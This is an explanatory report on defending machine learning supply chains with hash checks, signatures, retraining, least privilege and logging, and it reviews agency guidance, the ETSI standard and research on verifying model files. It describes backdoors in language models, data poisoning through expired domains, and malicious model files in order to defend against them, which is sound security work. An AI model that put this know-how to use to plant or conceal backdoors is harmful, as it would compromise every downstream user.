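# Hash checks, retraining on verified data, least privilege and logging as protections for machine learning supply chains

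## The machine learning supply chain and the controls recommended for it

A machine learning supply chain is the series of people, files and services involved in producing and using a model, from the collection of its training data to its everyday use. Most organisations download a dataset, a trained model and software packages made by strangers, then add their own work. Security engineers call any file passed along this chain an artifact. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves, are among the most valuable artifacts.

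Somebody who tampers with an artifact early in the chain can reach everyone who later relies on it, without attacking any of them directly. Four controls come up repeatedly in discussions of defence. A recipient can compare a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with one recorded earlier. An owner who distrusts a model can retrain it on verified data, meaning data whose origin and content someone checked and whose hash they recorded at the time. An organisation can practise least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the permissions its task requires, and it can keep logs. Each control acts at a particular point in the chain and relies on something it does not check, and its value depends heavily on both.

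### One model from data to deployment

In a hypothetical supply chain, a university laboratory trains a language model and publishes it on a hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models and datasets. A software company downloads the model and adapts it to sort incoming email. A hospital then buys the adapted model to sort its own.

The laboratory starts by collecting data. Some of it comes from a public dataset that is just a list of web addresses, and some from an outside firm that the laboratory pays to label examples. Attackers can exploit both sources. MITRE's *ATlAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and of mitigations that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, has entries on buying expired web domains that a dataset still lists and on altering the labels that a labelling service produces.

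Training combines the data with third-party software and often with somebody else's pre-trained model. For this reason, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the training environment a high-value target in *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). An intruder or disloyal employee with access to this environment can change the data after the laboratory has checked it, or edit the finished weights. MITRE records a 2020 case in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI had misconfigured its code repository so that anyone could register an account. An outside researcher found production credentials there, along with keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples.

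The laboratory publishes the model by uploading a file of its weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. An attacker may steal the laboratory's hub account or create a convincing imitation of it. In a slower attack, which MITRE lists as a "rug pull", the attacker publishes harmless versions until enough people depend on them, then releases a malicious one.

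The software company now loads the model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a smaller private collection of emails. It may also produce a quantized copy, with weights at lower precision, so that the model runs on cheaper machines. The company may inherit anything the laboratory's model contained. The laboratory's hashes no longer match the weights in use, since even legitimate training changes the file. The company then packs the model into a container image, a bundle holding a program and everything it needs to run, and stores the image in a registry. Researchers at the security firm Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private registries exposed on the internet, according to a summary by MITRE. About 70% of them allowed outsiders to write as well as read, and the images in the open registries contained more than 1,000 distinct AI models.

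At the hospital, an attacker can change what the model does without touching its weights, by altering prompt templates, tokenizer metadata or configuration files. Sometimes this works through functions that the software supports on purpose. If the hospital sends corrected classifications back to the company for the next round of training, the supply chain becomes a loop, with the hospital's mail as another source of training data. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) arranges the ATLAS attacks and mitigations by phases much like these. MLOps is the engineers' term for the routine of building, releasing and maintaining models.

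### The basic attacks

Data poisoning means planting malicious examples in training data so that a model trained on them behaves differently. For example, an attacker might buy an expired domain that an image dataset still links to and serve altered pictures from it. Some attacks make the model worse in general, while others aim to change only one narrow behaviour.

A backdoor is the narrowest sort: hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The hospital's email sorter might work perfectly except that it passes as safe any message containing a certain odd phrase. Tests on ordinary mail would show nothing wrong. Experimenters measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR):

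$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted}}{\text{all triggered inputs tested}}$$

Suppose testers add the phrase to 1,000 dangerous messages and the sorter passes 970 of them. The ASR is 97%. An untampered sorter also makes mistakes, and if it would have passed 30 of the same messages, a defence that brings the ASR down to 3% has done as well as the ASR can show. A low ASR can also be misleading, because a sorter so damaged that it blocks everything has an ASR of zero. A useful experiment therefore also reports accuracy on ordinary inputs. Calculating the ASR requires knowing the trigger, and a company with a suspicious download generally doesn't know it, unlike researchers who planted the backdoor themselves.

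Attackers can also edit a model's weights or replace the whole file without access to the training data. In 2023 a security researcher known as threlfall_hax created accounts on Hugging Face that impersonated real organisations. Employees of those organisations asked to join, and according to MITRE, the researcher could then replace any model the employees uploaded.

Some model files can contain code as well as numbers, and loading such a file may run the code on the recipient's computer. In 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had missed. The models opened a connection through which an attacker could control the victim's machine.

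Compromised software packages are the supply chain threat least specific to machine learning. An attacker either corrupts a genuine package or publishes a malicious one under a similar name. MITRE now also includes malicious packages published under names that language models invent when they recommend packages that do not exist. In 2024, a compromised AI library led users to unknowingly install cryptocurrency-mining malware (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

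These categories overlap. A backdoor can enter a model through poisoned data or edited weights, and a malicious package in a training environment can make those edits.

### What the agencies recommend

The Australian centre published its supply chain guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The changes in the revised version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), include new sections on quarantining outside data, testing model performance and revising an organisation's risk management. The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI wrote a narrower document on data security, dated May 2025, with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Cyber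 Security Centre (2025) hosts a copy. ATLAS is a reference work, and its July 2026 version contains 37 numbered mitigations.

All three recommend hash checks. In ATLAS mitigation AML.M0014, "Verify AI Artifacts", MITRE advises verifying the cryptographic checksum of every AI artifact. Separate entries cover code signing and dataset provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it.

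The data security document from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies goes into more detail. It recommends that whoever compiles a dataset attach a hash to every raw item, and that anyone who downloads it discard items that fail the check. The original data should carry a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved it, and whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Where feasible, the data should then be stored in a signed database that accepts additions but doesn't allow existing entries to be changed unnoticed. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The document also recommends verifying again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, which would cover what the hospital sends back to the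 software company.

In the eight-nation guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give less procedural detail but state more plainly that a hash verifies a file only against its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. They recommend keeping external data on isolated systems until it has passed automated tests, storing weights in formats that cannot execute code, and maintaining a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved.

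Recommendations for least privilege are scattered across the guidance. The eight nations mention it when they discuss how to deploy AI software. MITRE has one mitigation for access to stored models and training data (AML.M0005) and another for access to models in production (AML.M0019). Three more MITRE mitigations, all from October 2025, concern AI agents, which are programs in which a model acts through software tools. An agent that acts for a user should not have permissions that the user lacks. In its 2022 machine learning security principles, the NCSC had already asked for least privilege in the training environment, together with logs of access and modification. *UK: NCSC updates ML security principles* (DataGuidance, 2024) reports that the NCSC revised these principles in May 2024.

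The current ATLAS entry for logging is AML.M0024, "AI Telemetry Logging", though one cross-reference in the July 2026 version links instead to AML.M0021, which covers guidelines for generative AI. Telemetry here means records that a running system produces automatically. MITRE advises logging the inputs and outputs of every deployed model and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. The eight nations also recommend monitoring inputs and outputs for anomalies, and say that the data used for comparison must be sound.

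Retraining on verified data has the least support in these documents. None of the 37 ATLAS mitigations has that name. The six agencies recommend retraining, but as a remedy for data drift, the gradual change in the inputs a model receives after deployment. Correcting drift requires the newest data, whereas retraining after a suspected attack requires data that someone checked before the attacker could reach it.

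The eight nations also suggest a less demanding repair, model refining, which includes fine-tuning a model, compressing it, or pruning it (removing some of its weights or neurons) before use. They call these techniques effective, though often with some loss of performance, and say that they can help against some poisoning and embedded malware. In 2022 the NCSC listed pruning among several techniques for dealing with poisoned data, but it observed that academics had done most of the testing and suggested such methods only as a last resort. Its endorsement of the 2026 text may reflect a change of view or just a different drafting committee. Neither document reports a measurement that would settle how well the methods work.

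### What the European standard requires

The recommendations so far are advice, but the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted a formal standard on 8 December 2025, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian body EVS (2025) lists its version as valid from 31 December 2025, and the catalogue of iTeh Standards (2026) dates the Slovenian publication to 6 January 2026.

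A European standard is not legally binding by itself, and the Estonian entry lists no EU directive or regulation linked to this one. In its text, "shall" therefore marks what an organisation must do to claim conformity or to meet a customer's contract that requires the standard, while "should" marks a recommendation.

On that reading, three of the four controls are requirements, at least in part. Developers, a term that covers anyone who creates or adapts a model, shall release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. ETSI has no equally specific clause requiring recipients to compare the hashes, only a general duty to have processes and tools to track and authenticate assets. The hash clause also doesn't cover datasets. For public training data, developers shall document its source and how they obtained it, and should record at least the address and the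 date. ETSI explains that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all".

Developers must create separate environments for development and tuning, and must apply least privilege in them. An AI system that interacts with other systems must receive only the permissions its function requires. Organisations that deploy a model must log system and user actions, but analysing those logs is only recommended, so an organisation could comply without reading them.

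The standard's requirements are weaker for repair. Operators and developers must create, test and maintain a recovery plan, but ETSI only recommends restoring a known good state and does not require retraining. ETSI also did not design the standard for academics who build systems purely for research and will not deploy them. The laboratory in the example might reasonably consider itself out of scope, and the standard would then not guarantee the software company a hash from it.

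### Where each control acts

The official texts rarely quantify how well the recommended controls work. The six agencies say that about $1,000 is often enough to buy the control of a web-scale dataset needed to poison it effectively, and that $60 is sometimes enough. They give no figure for the share of such attacks that a hash check or a signed database would stop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners acknowledge that the effectiveness of the available security tools can be hard to verify, and leave users to assess the tools themselves.

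Broad lifecycle charts are also little help in choosing between controls. A table in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* marks access control, artifact integrity and supply chain security as present in all four phases from design to operation. The table below specifies more precisely at what point each control acts, and separates the two kinds of repair and the two ways of vouching for a file.

| Control | Where it acts | Prevents, detects or repairs | What it presupposes |
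|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check | On receipt of a file, and again before loading or training | Detects changes; prevents use if the recipient rejects a mismatch | A genuine reference hash, taken while the file was still sound |
| Digital signature | At publication, when the signer approves a hash, and on receipt | Detects files that the key holder did not approve | A key that no attacker holds, and a signer who approved a sound file |
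| Retraining from scratch on verified data | At the training stage, after suspicion arises | Repairs, by replacing the model | Data that is in fact clean, sound training software, and enough computing power |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Between download and deployment, or after suspicion arises | Attempts to repair the existing model | Some clean data, and a hidden behaviour that further training can remove |
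| Least privilege | Wherever a person, program or model holds permissions | Prevents some tampering and limits the damage from the rest | Correct permissions, and administrators and isolation software that the attacker does not control |
| Logging and telemetry | While people and systems are at work, from data collection to deployment | Detects, and supplies evidence for a repair | Records the attacker cannot alter, a sound baseline, and somebody who reads them |

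## How a hash check detects an altered model or dataset

A file's hash has the same length however large the file is. SHA-256, the function that most tools for checking models use, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives an unrelated one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Someone who recorded the hash of a 140 GB model last month can therefore check whether today's copy is identical without having kept the original.

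### What the hash function guarantees

There are far more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share a hash. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision. Accidental collisions are too rare to plan for. A set of *n* files contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches by chance with probability 1/2²⁵⁶. For a billion files, the probability of even one collision is about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{256}} \approx \frac{5\times 10^{17}}{1.16\times 10^{77}} \approx 4\times 10^{-60}$$

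or 4 in 10⁶⁰.

The check's security depends on how much work it takes to produce a matching file deliberately. Suppose a laboratory honestly publishes a model and an attacker wants to replace it with a different file that has the same hash. A hash function that makes finding such a file infeasible has second-preimage resistance. With SHA-256, an attacker trying files at random would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

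An attack is easier if the attacker can prepare both files and adjust each until their hashes match. Brute force then takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still infeasible. A hash function is collision resistant if no method is much faster than this. Collision resistance matters when the publisher is dishonest or an outsider can contribute to the file. Without it, a publisher could submit a harmless model for approval and later deliver a malicious one with the same hash.

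Simple checksums such as CRC-32 offer neither kind of resistance. CRC-32 has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a billion files would contain over 100 million matching pairs. An attacker can also calculate four bytes to add to a file to give it any checksum. Engineers designed CRC-32 to catch transmission errors, which it does well.

MD5 and SHA-1 hashes are long enough to make accidental collisions negligible, but researchers have learned to construct collisions deliberately. An ordinary computer can produce an MD5 collision in seconds. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Nobody has demonstrated a practical second-preimage attack on either function, so an old MD5 hash from an honest publisher still gives some protection against a substituted file. But the recipient rarely knows whether an attacker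 influenced the original file, and using SHA-256 instead takes little extra work.

*SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) attributes the trust in SHA-256 to more than twenty years of intense scrutiny. The function mixes each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. The record for collision attacks stood at 31 steps from 2013 until 2026, when *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 37. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (2026) then raised the record for practical attacks, meaning those that someone can actually run, from 31 steps to 35. In June 2026, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 38 steps with an attack that needs 2¹⁰⁴·³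 operations. The same method produced a 39-step attack on the related function SHA-512 but failed at 39 steps of SHA-256. This is fast progress after more than a decade at 31 steps, but the best attack is still 26 steps short of the full 64.

The NSA is more cautious and requires SHA-384 or SHA-512, longer members of the same family, for US national security systems. In a March presentation, Stern (2026) listed the same two functions in the agency's current suite, with no major revisions expected during the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though without an "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not identify the affected systems, so the announcement gives no particular reason to distrust SHA-256 but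 doesn't rule out a problem with it.

### The check on a small model folder

Suppose the university laboratory from the earlier example publishes its language model as a folder of four files. The shortened hashes here are invented.

| File | Size | SHA-256, first 8 characters |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 1 KB | 7d1f03a9 |
| tokenizer.json | 2 MB | c48e5b20 |
| weights-1.safetensors | 5 GB | 19ab66f7 |
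| weights-2.safetensors | 5 GB | e0527c3d |

The check then runs as follows:

1. The laboratory hashes each file.
2. It writes a manifest, a text file listing the name, size and hash of every file in a fixed order.
3. It hashes the manifest. This single value now depends on every byte in the folder.
4. The software company obtains the value and stores it as its reference hash, in a place where nobody who can replace the model can also write.
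5. After downloading the folder, the company hashes the manifest and compares the result with the reference hash. It then hashes each file and compares the result with the manifest.
6. If anything differs, or a file is missing or unlisted, the company rejects the folder.

An attacker who changes one number in weights-2.safetensors changes that file's hash, so it no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest to match, the manifest's own hash changes and no longer matches the reference hash. The attack succeeds only if the attacker can also replace the reference hash or get the company to skip a verification step.

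Checking only the largest or most obviously sensitive file is not enough. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in language models that look up information in a memory table. The attack changes six tensors (arrays of weights) that control how the model combines this information with the rest of its processing, and it can leave the table untouched. The researchers tested a verifier on a full production checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), using a signed manifest and steps much like those above. The verifier accepted the original and rejected the altered copy, flagging exactly the six changed tensors. It would have rejected any change to a listed file, so the test shows that the software worked but provides little evidence of how many attacks such checks would stop in practice.

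For a large dataset, a manifest can run to millions of lines, and a Merkle tree is often more convenient. It combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. If *H* is the hash function, *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of the four files and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, then

$$h_{12}=H(h_1\,\|\,h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\,\|\,h_4),\qquad r=H(h_{12}\,\|\,h_{34})$$

The root, *r*, is the reference hash. If the laboratory corrects the fourth file, it needs to recompute only *h*₄, *h*₃₄ and *r*. Someone who has only the third file can check it against *r* using two other hashes, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. For a dataset of a million images, the same check takes about 20 other hashes.

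*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses Merkle trees for another reason, to let many processors hash separate blocks of a file at once. Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file in sequence because each block of the calculation depends on the result of the previous one. The tree's root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the publisher and recipient must agree on the construction and the block size.

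### Where the check must sit

The check has to happen before any program loads the model, because code hidden in a model file, for example in Python's pickle format, can run during deserialization, while the program is still rebuilding the model. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that follows this order. The library reads the manifest, compares the file's size and SHA-256 hash with the recorded values, compares the installed software with a recorded list, and only then deserializes the model.

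The check must also cover the bytes that the program will load, which is harder to ensure in a large system. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this problem in Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers across many machines. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, and wrote some of the code under study.

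When somebody asks Kubernetes to start a program, security software called an admission controller can inspect the request and refuse it. This check works for a model packaged as a container image if the request identifies the image by its hash, because the container system then fetches exactly that image. But many organisations keep their models as loose files in cloud storage or on a hub. The request then contains only an address, and a helper program called the storage initializer later downloads whatever is there. An attacker can change the files at that address after the admission controller has approved the request.

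Of the four delivery routes Kliukovkin compared, two let an admission controller tie the request to the delivered bytes. For the other two, Kliukovkin concludes that the check belongs in the storage initializer, the last component under the platform's control that handles every byte. The proposed version for loose files, still under review when Kliukovkin described it, refuses to start the model if the hash is wrong, the verifier crashes or an expected signature is missing. It treats a missing signature as a failure because an attacker who controls the storage can easily delete one. Such an attacker could then stop the model from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts as the better outcome. The design also has a warning-only mode for organisations that are still migrating, which Kliukovkin says gives no protection.

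Even with this arrangement, the file could change between the check and its use. The verified copy is on a volume that other containers in the same group may be able to modify. If only the main container restarts, the initializer does not run again, so the model server reloads the copy without a new check.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) describe a similar gap when a computer's main processor (CPU) checks the weights and then passes them to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. They propose hashing on the GPU instead. However, their example loader reintroduces the gap because it reads a file to hash it, then opens the same path again to load the model. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads would go unnoticed. The loader also marks the file as verified before comparing its hash with anything.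 For models too large for the GPU's memory, they hash one chunk at a time and free the memory after each, so the system must load those chunks again before it can use them.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights in GPU memory, which comes closer to checking what the model will use when it runs. A program has normally opened the file by then, so an organisation whose file format can contain code would still need to check the file before opening it.

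Programs usually shuffle training data, which would change a hash that depends on order even if no item had been altered. Sentry therefore hashes each item and adds up the results, since a sum is the same in any order. It compares the total with the publisher's value only after it has processed the whole dataset. If the hashing runs alongside training, the model may have learned from an altered item before the mismatch appears, and the owner would have to discard that training. Hashing the dataset beforehand avoids this but requires reading the data twice.

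### Pinning to an exact version

A hub address normally leads to the latest version of a model, and the files behind labels such as "main" or "latest" can change. Pinning means requesting one exact version by an identifier that nobody can reassign, ideally a hash of the contents. A company that pins its download would not automatically receive the malicious update in a rug pull or any security fixes, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin.

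For a folder, Kliukovkin recommends pinning the manifest of file hashes rather than a single hash of all the files joined together. Joining the files loses the boundaries between them, so someone could move the last bytes of one file to the start of the next without changing the hash.

Kliukovkin also explains that it isn't enough for an admission controller to look up and approve the version a label currently points to, because the label may move before the download. The request has to include the approved hash, and the program that downloads the model has to check the files it receives against that hash. Without this check, a request for a specific version number still relies on the hub to deliver the right files.

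Hash checks can reveal mislabelled files even when no attacker is involved. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied how language models develop during training, using 48 public checkpoints from the Pythia family (six model sizes, each saved at eight points). Before the experiments, Xun hashed every weight file and required the hashes to differ between checkpoints. This exposed a corrupted series for the model with 2.8 billion parameters, in which supposedly different stages of training had identical weights. Xun then pinned the exact revision. The test needed no reference hash from the publisher because it only compared the files with one another. It would therefore have missed an altered checkpoint whose weights still differed from all the others.

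### What the check costs

Hashing time is roughly proportional to file size. In Dhekne's measurements, Modelstamp verified a 10 MiB file in 0.032 seconds and a 1 GiB file in 3.334 seconds, or about 310 MiB per second. At that rate, verifying a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16-bit precision (about 140 GB) would take a little over seven minutes. This estimate is extrapolated from much smaller files, which the computer had already read into memory before timing began.

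Kliukovkin measured the larger case directly, with files of random data in place of real weights. The results depend heavily on when the hashing happens:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could compute SHA-256 much faster than the data arrived. A separate pass over the 140 GB file added 53.4%, or nearly 20 minutes. Almost all of that time was spent rereading the file from a disk that delivered 125 MiB per second, because the file was too large for the machine's 32 GB of memory. The 14 GB file fit in memory, and its separate pass took about 13 seconds, which implies a rate of around 1,000 MiB per second, three times Modelstamp's.

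The seven-minute estimate is a fair guide to the work involved, but an organisation that hashes the file as it downloads would barely notice the delay. It does have to wait until the download finishes before opening the file, because the result isn't known until then.

The delivery route can affect startup time more than the hashing does. With 140 GB packaged as a container image, the first start took about 76 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for a plain download. Later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds because the image was already stored there, while the plain route took about 41 minutes to download everything again. An organisation that often restarts a model on the same machine therefore saves time by using a container image, which an admission controller can also check. Kliukovkin ran these tests on a single machine with the storage nearby, so they provide little evidence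 about delays over a wide network.

GPU hashing is useful when an organisation wants to check the same weights often, for example each time it loads them. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. In their main tests, Sentry's fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the top figure for SHA-3, another standard hash function. The best result for SHA-256 was lower, at about 52 times on a data centre GPU, partly because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The comparison also somewhat favours the GPU, because the CPU hashed each model in sequence although it had 64 cores that could have shared the work of a Merkle tree.

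The same paper reports that, with small batches, checking took 41% of the CPU's data-processing time for an image dataset and 76% for a text dataset. On the GPU, the shares fell to 13% and 5%.

Spoczynski and Melara are less precise about speed, stating in one place that GPU hashing reduces the check on a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds and in another that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure could hold only for data already in the GPU's memory. By their own numbers, the connection from main memory to the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so moving 100 GB takes at least three seconds. Reading a 100 GB file from Kliukovkin's disk would take nearly 13 minutes, and a GPU would not shorten that.

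### What a matching hash leaves open

The eight nations warn in their guidance that a hash check cannot detect tampering that happened before publication. If an attacker had poisoned the laboratory's training data, the software company would receive an exact copy of the backdoored model and every check would pass. *BadEngram* acknowledges that its own verifier has this limit, and that it also doesn't cover attacks on the process that builds and signs the model or changes made to the model after the check.

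The reference hash also needs better protection than the file. Many publishers put the two side by side, so an attacker who can replace one can replace both. Dhekne tested the Modelstamp library against eight kinds of tampering, some with an optional authentication code that the publisher and recipient compute from a shared secret key. The library rejected a changed file with its old manifest, and a manifest with an edited hash. When it required authentication, it also rejected an unsigned replacement and one made with the wrong key.

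Modelstamp accepted the other four. When the manifest was unsigned, an attacker could replace it along with the file, or edit its description of the model. Anyone with the shared key could authenticate a new file, and an attacker without the key could restore an older file and manifest that had once been valid. Dhekne had predicted all eight results from the design, so the even split does not indicate how often real attacks would succeed.

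A company can protect itself against the simplest replacement by keeping its own copy of the reference hash from when it first examined the model. On a first download, the company has no saved hash to compare against, so it needs to get the hash by a separate route or rely on a digital signature.

A mismatch does not prove an attack, because legitimate training changes the hash, and so does saving identical weights in a different file format. The hash does not show how large or important the difference is, so whoever makes a legitimate change has to record a new reference hash, and the recipient needs some reason to trust that person's work.

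Finally, the software used to load an unchanged model file may change. A different version of a library can alter how the model behaves, and a compromised package can interfere with it. Modelstamp therefore records the Python version and the versions of up to nine machine learning packages when it saves a model. In 14 tests, Dhekne changed packages that the saved model depended on, packages it did not use, both or neither, and Modelstamp reported exactly the relevant changes each time. For example, it detected an update of scikit-learn from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2 among six unrelated updates. By default, it warns about such a change but still loads the model. It does not record graphics drivers, and it would miss a malicious package with the expected version number because it compares version numbers and does not hash package contents.

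## Hash checks on training data gathered from the web

Many of the largest image datasets are published as tables in which each row holds the web address of an image and a caption. Anyone who wants the images runs a program that visits every address. DataComp CommonPool, for example, has 12.8 billion rows. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that every user of CommonPool therefore has to scrape the web again.

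Curators publish a list of image addresses instead of the images partly because the images in a dataset such as LAION-5B fill several hundred terabytes. Republishing other people's pictures also raises privacy and copyright problems. The curator therefore controls the list but not what the addresses lead to. Two companies that download the same dataset a year apart may receive different images, even though a hash of the list would match for both.

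Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how an attacker could exploit this. They called the attack split-view poisoning because the curator and the downloader see different content at the same address. The paper also introduced frontrunning poisoning, which works against datasets that include the content itself, such as copies of Wikipedia.

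### Split-view poisoning

Domain owners rent their domains, and if an owner stops paying, anyone else can register the domain. An attacker can search a dataset's public list of image addresses for lapsed domains and buy those that hosted the most images per dollar, or those whose images have useful captions. The attacker then serves new pictures at the old addresses. The captions and any copies downloaded earlier don't change, but everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the replacements.

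Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. They counted a domain as expired if lookups from two data centres in May and August 2022 all found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. The last column shows the minimum share of each dataset that someone could have bought for $1,000 at 2023 prices.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
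|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
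| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

The paper's text gives a slightly different range for $1,000, from 0.02% to 0.79%, perhaps left over from an earlier set of prices. Its best-known figure, $60, is the yearly cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively. It is generally easier to buy control of part of an older dataset, but new datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

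The six agencies' guidance presents these prices as the cost of "effective poisoning", which is a stronger claim, because buying control of some images does not guarantee any effect on a model. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect separately by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model that matches images with captions. The replaced images came from domains that would have cost at most $1,000 for each set of ten targets. Each target received 1,000 replacements, or about 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in six cases out of ten, and a safety filter mistook a harmless picture for an explicit one in nine out of ten. The $1,000 claim therefore holds for attacks on individual pictures. They did not test a $60 purchase, which would cover about 40 times as many images as one target needed, though not necessarily images with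 suitable captions.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloads these lists. They logged the requests and answered them with error messages. A visitor counted only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and if at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC-3M belonged to a reseller that was showing advertisements.

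### A hash for every item

The defence is to add a column of hashes to the table. When the curator collects image *x*ᵢ, they also record its hash, *h*ᵢ = *H*(*x*ᵢ). The downloader hashes whatever arrives from the address and discards it if the result differs from *h*ᵢ. This works against split-view poisoning because the curator recorded the hash before the attacker bought the domain, so any image the attacker substitutes will fail the check. The table, like any manifest, needs its own protection.

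The price is that the check also rejects harmless changes. Websites routinely resize images, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of CC-3M from 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded the dataset again:

- Of 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online.
- Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

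The check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, and nearly all of them were presumably harmless. A company that downloads the images soon after they are hashed should lose fewer.

A perceptual hash, which stays similar when a picture changes only slightly, would keep many of these images from being rejected. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so it gives little protection against deliberate replacement.

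Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six then added hashes of the image contents: the four from LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, and the two Conceptual Captions sets, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. CommonPool, a later dataset, has a SHA-256 hash for each image, which *DataComp* (2023) describes as a safeguard against poisoning. Three other datasets that appeared after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes.

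Carlini and colleagues describe LAION's hashes as SHA-256, but LAION (2024) states that it computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023, in response to their study. Either hash would still stop an attacker who buys a domain after the hashing, but not necessarily one who controlled the image before it. LAION had released the dataset in 2022, so any replacement already in the copy it hashed would pass the check.

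Hashes can also help identify illegal images in a dataset. After researchers at Stanford found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, LAION compared its stored hashes with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. LAION also argues that the hashes keep unknown images out of the revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, but this is true only for people who run the check.

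Most people who download training images from the web probably don't check their hashes. The program img2dataset made about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged, and they added a verification option to it. According to its PyPI documentation, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of every image by default but compares it with a reference hash only if the user asks, so the default setting doesn't filter out poisoned images. The documentation recommends verification to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some rejected images are still good. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's creators made its hashes optional for the same reason, since many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

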